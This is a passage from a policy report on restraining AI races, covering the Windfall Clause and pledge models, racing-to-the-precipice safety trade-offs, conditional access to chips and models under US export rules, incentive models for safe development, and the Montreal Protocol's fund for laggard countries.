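where τ is the time spent on safety research before deployment, λ is how quickly that research makes the system safe, k is the factor by which sharing multiplies the projects' value and μ is their normal growth rate. Suppose that in the example it took two years of research to reach π = 0.7, that the projects grow at 50% a year and that each is worth 20. Sharing that adds 5% to their value would earn the two developers 2 in total, but the fee would be about 3.6, so they would refuse.

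A larger deal wouldn't help, because the fee grows in proportion to the gain. The developers would join only if their projects were worth more than about 36 each, well above the value of 24 at which each wants to deploy first. The matchmaker could charge less, but the fee would then no longer cover the harm. Kapelko's working hypothesis, that large developers would gain far more from sharing than any reasonable fee, fails in this example.

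Kapelko proves that the Suicide Region closes in a finite time if deals continue at a steady rate. When safety research starts from a low level, doubling the number of deals shortens the upper bound on that time by only about 29%. The matchmaker also has to start while the projects are well below the preemption threshold, or a developer may deploy before the region closes.

These results depend on the funded research not making AI much more capable. If it adds more than a certain amount to capabilities, no number of deals is enough. In a stricter version of the model, where safety builds up gradually, even a slight addition means too many deals would be counterproductive. Kapelko suggests funding only projects whose results correlate weakly with general capability, but concedes that there is no agreed way to decide which work on understanding models' internals meets that standard.

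The scheme would also be a poor bargain for a leader trying to protect its lead. The two developers split the gain equally, so if the leader's project is worth 30 and the laggard's is worth 10, a deal that adds 5% to their combined value would raise the leader's by about 3% and the laggard's by 10%, before the fee. Neither would have promised to slow down, so a leader that wanted restraint in return would have to make it a condition of sharing.

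## Can a promise to share future profits buy restraint?

A company can promise now to share any profits it later makes from extremely powerful AI. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed a contract under which AI companies would donate part of their profits if those profits ever became extraordinarily large. Their main concerns were inequality and mass unemployment, but other researchers have since asked whether the same contract could make an AI race less dangerous.

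### What a company would owe

The proposal treats an annual pre-tax profit as a windfall if it is at least about 1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the payments with a schedule that works like income tax, so each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket.

| Profit as a share of world output | Share of profit in this bracket that the company gives away |
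|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In an example from O'Keefe and colleagues, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It would owe nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2,412 billion and 20% of the remaining $2,320 billion. That comes to about $488 billion, or just under 10% of its profit. A company whose profit equaled 20% of world output would owe about 34% of it, and the average rate could never exceed 47%. They found no company in history that would have reached the 20% bracket. Apple's profit in 2018 was about 0.06% of world output, too little to owe anything.

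Supporters of profit-sharing promises argue that signing one could still benefit a company by winning public goodwill, making recruitment easier and giving governments less reason to seize its profits. The mining company Union Minière acted on similar fears after making a fortune from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946 it offered the colonial government of the Belgian Congo a large sum for social welfare. The governor declined because he didn't want to draw attention to how much the company had earned.

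### Softening defeat or paying for limits

Sharing profits could restrain a race in two ways. It could make losing less bad, so companies would have less reason to cut corners to avoid losing. Or the leader could share profits only with rivals that accepted limits. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, list versions of both among the reasons a leading state might share AI's benefits with other countries.

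The original clause can at most make losing the race less bad for a rival, because it pays humanity at large and the rival would benefit just as much if it kept racing. Each rival's share would also be small. If the winner earned 20% of world output and its donations were split equally among everyone alive, people in China would receive about 6% of the winner's profit. In the worked example from earlier sections, the laggard needed at least 19% of the value of a deal before it would stop racing.

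### A model of cutting corners

Whether developers take more care when losing is less bad for them depends on how much they gain by being careless. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a simple model of this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s builds the AI first. Its AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

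A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If another team wins safely, it gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins safely, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that the enmity e is 0.5, that all teams know each other's capability, and that the leader's capability is 0.2 higher than the second team's. The second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level at least 0.2 below the leader's. If the leader's safety level is s, overtaking is worth about s − 0.2 to the second team, and losing is worth 0.5s. These are equal when s = 0.4. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would overtake it, so the leader chooses 0.4 and accepts a 60% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level is the capability gap divided by the enmity, up to a maximum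 of 1.

The average risk depends on how many teams there are and what they know. If two teams have capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, and e is again 0.5, the risk of disaster is 23% when they know each other's capabilities, 19% when each knows only its own, and zero when neither knows even its own. With five teams that know each other's capabilities, the risk rises to 45%.

### What a pledge does to the race

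Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added a pledge to this model. The winner donates a share, τ, of the prize. They also add "donation enmity", d, which is 0 if companies value donated money as much as money they keep, and 1 if they think donating it is as bad as a disaster. The pledge reduces the enmity that matters for the race from e to

e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

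The table applies this to the example above, with a capability gap of 0.2 and companies that value a donated dollar at 80 cents (d = 0.2).

| Share pledged | Profit at which the 2020 schedule requires it | Chance of avoiding disaster | Worth to the leader | Worth to the second team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 2% of world output | 44% | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| 34% | 20% of world output | 57% | 0.53 | 0.34 |
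| 65% | Never | 100% | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 100% | Never | 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Both companies gain from every pledge in the table, because the race becomes much safer. But the original schedule would help only modestly. A 34% pledge would cut the average risk of disaster across all possible gaps between two companies from 23% to 17%.

A pledge makes no difference to safety if the leader is far enough ahead to be fully careful anyway. It also makes no difference if companies dislike donating as much as they dislike a disaster, because they would then compete just as hard for the remaining profits.

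The model assumes that each added unit of care slows development by the same amount, and that developers respond to small changes in their incentives. If they respond more slowly, a pledge would have less effect than the table shows.

### Which companies would sign?

Bova and colleagues find that companies would often agree to pledge the entire prize if nobody knows who is ahead. With the values used above, two companies would do so if d were below about 0.42. With five companies the limit is about 0.67, because a five-way race is so dangerous that they would give up more to make it safe.

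Once the companies know their positions, agreement depends on the leader, because any pledge that suits the leader also suits the others. A leader with a gap of 0.2 would prefer some pledge to none if d was at most about 0.71. But a leader that is fully safe would only lose by signing.

The formulas used by Bova and colleagues suggest that a leading company would often want to withdraw from a pledge it had signed early, although the researchers conclude that this would be rare. Suppose two companies had pledged everything, with d at 0.2. The leader would get 0.8 under the pledge, but it would do better without one whenever the gap in capability was larger than 0.4. If capabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 2, that would happen 64% of the time with two companies and 33% of the time with five. A windfall clause is therefore easiest to sustain among close competitors, such as the top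 American companies, and hardest with a leader that is well ahead.

Companies also have a reason to stay out while others sign. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that investors might prefer companies that hadn't promised away their profits. They suggest letting signatories sell new shares with a prior claim on the windfall. Bova and colleagues propose that the clause take effect only once every competitor has signed. Each competitor would then have a veto, and Chinese companies would have to be included. O'Keefe and colleagues think Chinese company law is fairly favourable to corporate giving, though none of them is an expert in it.

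### Paying the rival directly

In the same example, if the leader chose full safety, the second team could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.8, for an expected payoff of just under 0.8. Letting the leader win would give the second team only 0.5. A payment worth 0.3, forfeited if it overtook, would remove its incentive to do so. The leader could easily afford this, because its own expected payoff before the payment would rise from 0.4 to 1.

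Paying the rival directly would cost less than a general pledge if the companies valued a donated dollar at less than about 58 cents. At d = 0.2, however, the 65% pledge costs the leader only 0.13, because the leader values most of what it gives away.

The rival would have to trust the leader to pay, because the profits would arrive only after the rival had held back and the leader had won. The leader could reduce this problem by handing over shares at the start, which the rival would forfeit if inspectors found it cheating.

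### Could a court enforce the promise?

A company that owed $488 billion a year could spend far more trying to escape the contract than anyone spent writing it. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, an analysis of English law by a law student, argues that breaking the contract might often be cheaper than honoring it. Courts usually award damages for what the other side has lost. If that loss depends on a future windfall, the judge has to estimate how likely the windfall was, and may award nothing if the chance seems "remote speculation". A company could therefore break the contract cheaply while a windfall still seemed far-fetched.

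The court could instead order the company to keep its promise, unless the promise was purely a gift or the order would force the company to break a contract with someone who had acted in good faith. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that a court will make it pay the full $488 billion, and that a lawsuit would cost $1 billion. Breaking the promise then has an expected cost of about $147 billion, less than a third of the cost of keeping it.

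The analysis recommends giving the company something in return for its promise, so that the promise isn't a gift, and letting a panel of experts value any loss. The company would probably push for experts who doubted that a windfall was coming. A suggestion more likely to work is to promise shares instead of cash, because English courts treat some shares as irreplaceable and are more willing to order a company to hand them over.

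O'Keefe and colleagues are more optimistic about American law, and think it would make even a promised gift to charity binding. They concede that a company with a windfall would be one of the most powerful organizations in the world and might bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest safeguards such as giving the recipients a stake in the company and access to any AI that would help the company in court.

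A company could also try to move its profits out of reach. To prevent this, O'Keefe and colleagues propose binding the parent company and counting the profits of all its subsidiaries. Shareholders couldn't simply take the money first, because a company has to allow for its debts before it pays dividends. If the company sold its AI to one that hadn't signed, the sale price would count as profit, so its shareholders would lose out unless the buyer paid full value.

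That last answer works best when everyone can see what the technology is worth. A company that licensed an unfinished system to an outsider for a lump sum might owe little, and the court wouldn't undo the deal if the buyer had acted in good faith.

### A promise that is cheap when companies make it

Many large American corporations are registered in Delaware, where directors can give away a company's money only within reason. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the clause by its expected cost on the day the company signs. They suppose that a company in 2019 has a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards. Discounted at 10% a year, the expected cost is about $649 million, roughly 57% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015.

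The figure is much larger for a company closer to success. If the payments were due to start in ten years and the chance were 20%, the same method would give about $340 billion, which a board would have trouble defending as a reasonable gift. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the clause becomes harder to sell as a company's prospects improve. They also note that signing is evidence that a company does not expect a windfall soon. An early signature should therefore do little to reassure rivals, unless the company is still bound when its prospects improve.

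Bova and colleagues found that developers can often agree on a profit-sharing clause more easily late, once everyone knows who is ahead. Their answer is different because they count the safety the leader gains as well as the money it gives up. A leader in a close race does gain safety, but one that is comfortably ahead gains little to offset the money.

### Who would spend the money?

The effect on the race also depends on who controls the donations. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that in practice the winning company's managers would. If a founder owns 10% of a company that would donate half its profits, the clause cuts the founder's share of the profits from 10% to 5% but gives the founder a say over another 50%, which could go to favoured political causes. Some founders would prefer that, and their rivals might be horrified by it.

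In the model, d would then be low for the winner and high for the losers, whereas Bova and colleagues assume it is the same for everyone. The pledge could even make companies race harder. O'Keefe and colleagues intend the money to go to a separate distributor, but they also suggest giving companies some influence over how it is spent to get them to sign. The obvious remedy is for all the companies to name the same beneficiaries in advance.

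### When the prize is security

*Sharing the AI Windfall* warns that money may not be enough for a state that fears what its rival might do with powerful AI. The clause leaves control of the technology with the winner, and O'Keefe and colleagues would give recipients only non-voting shares. Clare and colleagues note that sharing money may do little for countries that want to take part in developing AI. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) observe in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that governments already restrict what they share because they see AI as a national security matter.

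If only half of what a state wants from winning is money, and the rest is safety from its rival, the 65% pledge in the table would cover about a third of the whole prize. It would raise the chance of avoiding disaster from 40% to about 55%, rather than to 100%.

### Has any company made such a promise?

When *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* was discussed in about 2023, its author knew of no company that had signed a windfall clause and set up a legally binding trust to carry it out. OpenAI had adopted a related measure in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment.

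OpenAI's largest commitment of this kind is now the OpenAI Foundation's stake in the company, which Pritchard's *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (2026) puts at 26%. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), the Foundation's interests in the company were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, made up of about $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares.

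The Foundation's 26% stake is more generous than the Windfall Clause at most levels of profit. If OpenAI earned $5 trillion in a year, the Foundation's share would be $1.3 trillion, compared with $488 billion under the clause. The clause would yield more only if profits exceeded about 13% of world output. However, the Foundation gets cash only if the company pays dividends or the Foundation sells shares, and new investors could dilute its stake.

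The Foundation already owns its shares, so it doesn't have to sue anyone for them. But it has wide discretion over when and how to spend the money. It gave away about $41 million in 2025. In December 2026, TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* reported that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months, about 0.6% of the value of its holdings.

OpenAI has also discussed giving shares to the US government, an idea Deutscher (2026) covered in July in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*. Torres (2026), in *OpenAI Offers US Government a 5% Equity Stake*, wrote that the shares would go to a government investment fund and that talks were still under way.

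| Promise | Who would benefit | Is it binding? | What it asks of rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Humanity at large | Yes, if a company signs, but courts might not make it pay in full | Nothing in the original; signing too in Bova and colleagues' version |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | Causes the Foundation chooses | The Foundation owns the shares, but no fixed schedule governs its giving | Nothing |
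| Proposed 5% stake | The US government | Not as of July 2026 | Nothing |

Neither of OpenAI's arrangements would pay a rival to slow down. The Foundation's stake might make losing slightly less bad for competitors that approve of its grants. A government stake would not do this for a Chinese developer, and it would give Washington a financial reason to want OpenAI to win.

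## Can access to chips and models be tied to safety standards?

Under conditional access, the leader supplies chips or AI models only to countries or companies that meet stated standards. These might cover how developers test dangerous models, or how well they protect chips and weights from theft. A rival that depends on the leader for chips or models has more to lose today than one that has only been promised a share of future profits.

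Whether a laggard accepts safety standards as a condition of access depends on what it could get elsewhere. Suppose the leader's chips are worth 10 a year to the laggard, the best substitute is worth 3, and meeting the standards costs 4. The laggard would comply, because complying leaves it with 6 and refusing leaves it with 3. If the substitute were worth 7, the laggard would refuse.

The laggard also has to believe that complying will get it the chips. If the leader might still refuse for some other reason, the laggard should comply only if it puts its chance of approval at 57% or higher.

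### Why chips give more leverage than models

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, notes that TSMC in Taiwan makes 90% of them, and that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. He also says that the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90% of the supply chain's value. A few governments can therefore cut off almost any country from these chips, but they have to act together, because the United States can't control ASML's exports without help from the Dutch government.

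Chips are also physical objects, so a customs officer can stop a shipment and an inspector can count the chips in a data centre. By contrast, anyone with a copy of a model's weights can make another for almost nothing. Developers also keep needing more chips to train new models and run existing ones, so a supplier can renew its conditions with each order.

The main weakness of chips as leverage is that a seller can't take them back. A laggard that breaks the rules loses its next shipment but keeps the chips it already has, so it has a reason to stockpile before breaking them. Renting out computing power avoids this problem. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) point out in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that a provider can grant, adjust or withdraw access to computing power in its own data centres as needed.

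Access to a model that runs on the developer's computers is even easier to withdraw, because the developer can cut off a customer within minutes. The developer can also see what the customer asks the model to do. But the customer can usually switch to another company's model just as quickly, or download one. By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight model was only about three months behind the best proprietary ones in December 2026. Chips are harder to replace, since Huawei is expected to produce only about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. A Chinese company that lost access to American models would have to accept a slightly worse one, but without American chips it might not find enough computing power at any price.

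### What a supplier can adjust

A supplier can offer many levels of access between full access and none, and can change the level as a recipient's behaviour changes. The simplest approach would be for a leader to give its newest model to countries that meet the standard and an older one to everybody else, so that each release renewed the reward for complying. However, if anyone can download a model that is three months behind the best, access to a proprietary model much older than that is worth little.

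Monitoring lets a supplier check how a customer uses the supplier's model, but reveals little about what the customer does on its own machines. For rented chips, Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud providers classify customers' workloads to check that nobody is using shared computing power to train a high-risk model. A lagging developer may not want its rival to know even that much, which is another example of Coe and Vaynman's transparency–security trade-off.

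A supplier could slow AI research while preserving the ordinary benefits of a model by limiting its speed or how many copies a customer can run. Such limits would hardly affect a hospital that needs a few hundred answers a day, but a developer that wanted thousands of copies to work on its next AI system would lose most of the value.

A supplier could also provide computing power for running existing models but not for training new ones. It could enforce this limit most easily in its own data centres. Enforcing it elsewhere would require hardware controls on the chips, which Dennis and colleagues say need substantial additional research. A laggard with plenty of computing power for running models could still make progress, because developers use the output of powerful models as training data for new ones, and extra computing power at the time of use can improve a model's answers.

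The leader can either hand over a model's weights, which it can't take back, or provide remote access. Remote access preserves its leverage but makes recipients dependent on it, which they have good reason to fear. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that had planned around shared AI could end up more vulnerable than before if the leader withdrew it.

These restrictions all lower the value of the leader's offer. In the earlier example, if monitoring, speed limits and an older model reduced the value of access from 10 to 6, the laggard would refuse a standard that meant a loss of 4.

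### A club that shares chips

O'Keefe, also the lead author of *The Windfall Clause*, proposes an agreement with three commitments. Members would regulate the most advanced AI at home and share its benefits, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also keep advanced chips, large amounts of cloud computing and high-risk model weights away from non-members that might undercut the rules. The shared benefits would compensate members for the cost of regulation. A member that didn't comply would risk being expelled and losing access to advanced AI hardware and software.

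One proposed condition is that members make sure developers test models for dangerous capabilities before releasing them. It is one of the few conditions proposed or tried so far that concern safe development. Each country would set its own policy for models without such capabilities, which makes joining less burdensome. Other members and experts from a central organization would check compliance, and powerful states would also use their intelligence services.

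O'Keefe recognises a conflict between making the benefits attractive and making them safe to give. A country that received chips and weights could leave the agreement and keep them. His list of possible benefits therefore leans towards things that do less to help a country build its own frontier models, such as subsidised access, capacity reserved for running models, and cash.

He also thinks the plan works best if private companies do most of the AI development and governments regulate them in good faith. A government that saw AI as vital to its security might regulate its leading company leniently, or build advanced systems itself and exempt them from the rules. The countries with the most to gain from winning a race would be the most tempted to do this.

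### Certificates for countries

A second design is modeled on aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each country oversees its airlines, but has little power to punish a country that does it badly. The US Federal Aviation Administration can ban that country's airlines from operating in the United States. China and the European Union have related policies, so a country has to meet at least some of the international standards if it wants its airlines to fly to the largest markets.

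Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, want a similar body to certify countries' regulation of AI. To earn a certificate, a country might have to license three things:

- the development and release of any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, for example 10^24 operations;
- companies that train models with large amounts of computing power;
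- data centres above a certain size, for example 1,000 specialized chips, which could not serve unlicensed developers.

National regulators would inspect the companies, so a leading company wouldn't have to admit foreign officials who might pass on its secrets. The international body would check that the regulators were doing their job. It could also monitor companies directly for small countries that asked it to.

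Participating countries would stop exporting chips to uncertified countries and refuse to import any product whose supply chain relied on AI from them. An export ban gives no leverage over a country that makes all its own chips, but an import ban could, because that country may still want to sell its goods abroad. The Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer similarly restricted trade with countries that didn't join.

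International agreements are often poorly enforced because each member would rather leave the punishing to someone else. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification, so that a country that kept trading with uncertified ones would lose its own certificate. Members would then have to organize to avoid enforcing the rules. But the scheme would be harder to launch, and it could unravel if an important market left, because the other members would have fewer customers to lose and so less reason to stay.

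The design has two larger gaps. It covers only civilian AI, so countries could keep racing in military and intelligence projects. Trager and colleagues also expect that a certificate would probably be necessary but not sufficient for receiving chips, because exporters restrict sales for other reasons too. If China adopted every safety standard and still couldn't buy the chips, the scheme would give it no reason to comply. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar rule, under which states without certified regulation could not import advanced chips. To persuade a rival, such a rule would need to come with a promise that states with certified regulation could import them.

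### Resources, access or profits?

Dennis and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), divide what a leader could share into three groups: the resources used to build AI, access to finished systems, and the money AI earns. They focus mainly on spreading benefits to poorer countries, but the division is also useful for deciding what to offer a competitor.

Resources such as chips, data and training methods do the most to help a recipient build its own models, so they are the most valuable to a laggard and the most dangerous for the leader to share. A developing country may need several resources at once, since it can't do much with chips if it has no skilled engineers. China already has the engineers and the data, so chips alone would help it a great deal.

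Access to finished systems gives recipients much of the practical benefit of AI without the means to build a rival, but it can be expensive. In January 2025 ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month everywhere, and a year's subscription was at least a fifth of average annual income per person in low-income countries. Discounts would be a cheap way to win those countries' support for a safety standard, but would do little to persuade a government trying to build its own frontier models.

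Money is the most flexible incentive, which also makes it the hardest to keep out of AI development. A state could spend a cash payment on chips, or spend it on schools and use its existing school budget to buy chips.

Some data and software are safe to share with a rival because they are useful mainly for avoiding a common danger. Dennis and colleagues mention that the United States gives other countries, including China, data that help prevent satellite collisions. The closest equivalent in AI might be software that detects cyberattacks or new diseases. But the leader would have little reason to withhold such tools from a rival, so they would give it little leverage in negotiations.

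Conditions on access can also look like coercion. Dennis and colleagues worry that deals forbidding a recipient from developing competing models could prevent it from building an independent industry. A restraint agreement would place a similar limit on a laggard. A government is more likely to accept such a condition if the leader accepts limits as well.

### What the United States has asked for

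The most ambitious attempt at conditional access was the US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it divided countries into three groups: close allies, which faced almost no restrictions; countries under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia, which remained cut off; and a middle group that included most countries.

BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) explains how middle-tier countries could get chips. BIS would presume in favour of approving each licence until a country reached its quota, then refuse further ones. Small orders didn't count towards the quota. Companies could also apply for a status that let them build data centres abroad without a separate licence for each shipment. If a company from the United States or an allied country held the broadest version of this status,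 it had to keep at least 75% of its advanced chips in the United States and allied countries, and could put no more than 7% in any other single country. American companies with this version also had to keep at least half of their advanced chips in the United States.

The rule also restricted exports of the weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more. It exempted open-weight models, along with closed models less powerful than the best open one. BIS evidently saw no point in guarding a model when anyone could download a better one. But the exemption meant a foreign company could loosen the American controls by releasing a strong enough open model.

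BIS offered access to those willing to accept "certain safety and security mitigations," but the conditions it set for data centres were mostly about security. It asked operators for a credible plan or a good record on physical security, cybersecurity and staff vetting. Operators also had to comply with US export law, respect human rights and have no ties to military end users. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) includes among the reasons for the rule the danger that AI could help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction. Safety was therefore part of the motive, but BIS pursued it by controlling who had the technology. The conditions described here didn't include requirements for how developers test or align their models.

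The rule never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS objected that the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. BIS told its officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement. The formal repeal was slower, and CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, still included the data-centre guidelines in August 2026.

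Secure data centres and competent regulators take years to build, but the American terms that would have rewarded countries for building them lasted four months. Governments will remember this when deciding whether to meet another American standard. A condition in a treaty, or in a law that Congress would have to repeal, would give them a better basis for investing.

The administration then negotiated country by country. According to a White House fact sheet of May 2025, the United Arab Emirates agreed to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it was building at home, and to bring its security rules closer to American ones to keep chips from reaching other countries. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of two Gulf companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia,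 provided they met security and reporting requirements. These conditions concerned investment and the diversion of chips.

Sales to China came with different terms. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, which was a generation behind its best, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The licensing policy BIS issued the following month required safeguards against military use and testing of the chips by an independent laboratory in the United States, and it capped shipments to China at half the volume sold to American customers. These terms were meant to protect US supply and military advantage, and set no conditions on how Chinese companies develop AI.

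The BIS rule of November 2026 on renting chips abroad depends on where a customer has its headquarters, so a careful Chinese developer faces the same restriction as a reckless one. Congress has been considering changes that would tighten controls without adding a safety standard. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require a way to verify the location of exported chips, to guard against smuggling. The GAIN AI Act would let American buyers purchase chips before sellers could export them to China and certain other countries. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block particular sales to China, much as it can block arms sales.

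Conditions that prevent theft and smuggling still help a leader that wants to slow down, because it has less time to spare if its rival can steal the weights. They also show that governments can attach detailed requirements to chips and check compliance with some of them. A government could use the same licences to require tests for dangerous capabilities. But each condition reduces what the recipient gains from access. In the first example, access was worth 7 more than the substitute. If security and investment terms already reduced that gain by 5, the recipient would reject any safety standard that reduced it by more than 2.

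### When do penalties work better than rewards?

A leader can penalize careless developers by cutting off access they already have, or reward careful ones with extra access. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares the two approaches using a mathematical model and computer simulations.

In the model, pairs of developers race for a large prize. A safe developer pays for precautions and moves at a speed of 1. An unsafe developer skips them and moves faster, say at 1.5, but if it wins, it may cause a disaster and lose everything. Developers tend to copy whoever is doing better, so successful strategies spread.

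At a speed of 1.5, everyone is better off being safe if the risk of disaster is above 33%. But when safe and unsafe developers are equally common, the safe ones do better only if the risk is above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, unsafe development spreads even though it leaves everyone worse off.

Han and colleagues then let safe developers change other developers' speed by giving up some of their own. The table applies their formulas to the same example, assuming a long race with a very large prize.

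| What safe developers do | Risk above which they outperform unsafe ones |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% |
| Slow unsafe developers by 1, at a cost of 1 | 60% |
| Slow unsafe developers by 1.5, at a cost of 1.5 | 33% |
| Speed up safe developers by 1, at a cost of 1 | 78% |
| Speed up safe developers by 1, at a cost of 0.5 | 67% |

Penalties help even when they slow the punisher as much as the offender, and they work best when they stop the offender completely. Rewards help only if they speed up the recipient by more than they slow the giver. A safe developer also does best by accepting rewards and giving none. In the simulations, few developers gave rewards for long, although the rewards still helped safe behaviour spread.

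Penalties can do harm when the risk is low. In the model, faster development is better for everyone if the risk is 10%, but strong penalties that are easy to impose can still suppress it. Rewards didn't have this effect. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are safer when the risk is unknown, and that penalties may be better when it is clearly high.

This suggests that a chip supplier should start by giving better access to developers who meet a safety standard, and cut off those who don't once there is good evidence of danger. Shared computing power could meet the model's condition for a useful reward, since a laggard short of chips may gain more from an extra one than the leader loses. But the model leaves out some important features of an AI race. A real disaster could harm everybody, not only the careless winner, which would strengthen the case for penalties at lower levels of risk.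 A developer that has been slowed down could also go to another supplier.

### Substitutes

Withholding chips gives the laggard a strong reason to make its own. Suppose the substitute in the first example, worth 3 today, improves by 1 a year while the laggard can buy the leader's chips and by 2 a year if it can't. The laggard will accept a standard that costs it 4 until the substitute is worth 6. The leader's leverage would last three years if it kept selling, but only a year and a half if it stopped. A leader that expects to need its leverage later therefore has a reason not to use all of it now.

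O'Keefe thinks an independent Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken his proposed agreement unless China joined. That would be a reason to negotiate before the industry matures, and it matters for any plan to trade export controls for a treaty.

Chinese substitutes for Nvidia chips are improving, though unevenly. In December 2026, the news site TechNode reported DeepSeek's statement that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model (*DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*). This doesn't show that Huawei can make enough chips, or that they can train a new frontier model, which usually requires a very large number of chips working closely together. But if Chinese companies can serve their customers with domestic chips, they can save their Nvidia chips for training, and a cut-off would do less damage to their business.

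Substitutes for American models are already good enough that American companies choose them. The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) that startups and large companies were adopting Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customize and work well. The House committee chairs' examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. If American companies are content with these models, the threat of losing access to American ones is unlikely to persuade a foreign government to accept burdensome limits. The import ban that Trager and colleagues propose would also be hard to enforce against software that anyone can download for free.

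Supplying a rival with chips risks helping it catch up. Dennis and colleagues cite research by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which sharing technology with a laggard can improve its chance of winning enough to draw it into a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. Even a laggard that signs an agreement can use its stronger position to ask for more.

In the worked example from earlier sections, the laggard had a 25% chance of winning and needed at least 19% of the value of a deal. If the leader offered chips that the laggard could keep, and these raised its chance to 35%, it would need at least 27%, so the leader would have to give up a larger share to get a deal. Rented computing power avoids most of this problem, because a laggard that left the agreement would lose access to it and have roughly the same chance of winning as before. It would keep only what it had learned or trained in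 the meantime.

The best offer is something the lagging developer badly wants, can't easily replace and would lose if it broke the agreement. In late 2026, large amounts of rented computing power for training seem to come closest. The American rule of November 2026 makes it harder for Chinese companies to rent this computing power, but the US government could issue licences to those that accept a safety standard.

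## What does the Montreal Protocol show about paying laggards to join?

The Montreal Protocol is probably the most successful attempt to pay reluctant countries to accept limits on a technology. Governments agreed to it in 1987 to protect the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet radiation. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, air conditioners and foams, destroy ozone, as do halons, then common in fire extinguishers. Rich countries made and used most of these chemicals, but they couldn't protect the ozone layer alone, because poorer countries were starting to industrialize with the same cheap products.

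### Why China and India stayed out

The original treaty let developing countries delay their cuts by ten years if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person each year. It also put pressure on outsiders by requiring members to stop trading the chemicals with countries that hadn't joined.

DeSombre (2000) explains in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* why this wasn't enough, drawing on an earlier study of the treaty's fund written with Joanne Kauffman. Countries that imported their CFCs had to join to be sure of getting more, but countries that could make their own didn't need to, and several of them could have formed a rival trading bloc. Mexico was the only developing country able to make these chemicals that signed at first. China and India stayed out, and the environmental group Friends of the Earth estimated that the two alone would account for a third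 of the world's CFC consumption by 2008.

### The London offer

In June 1990 the members met in London and agreed that industrialized countries would phase out CFCs by 2000 instead of halving their use. They also created a fund to help developing countries comply. The United States had at first opposed a fund because it feared having to pay for other environmental problems too.

The UN Environment Programme's *Report of the Second Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) gives the budget as $160 million over three years, with up to $80 million more "when more countries become Parties". These terms don't name China or India, but Mostafa Tolba, who headed the programme, had reminded the meeting that two of the countries still outside the treaty had over a third of the world's people. Britain likewise offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers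 joined.

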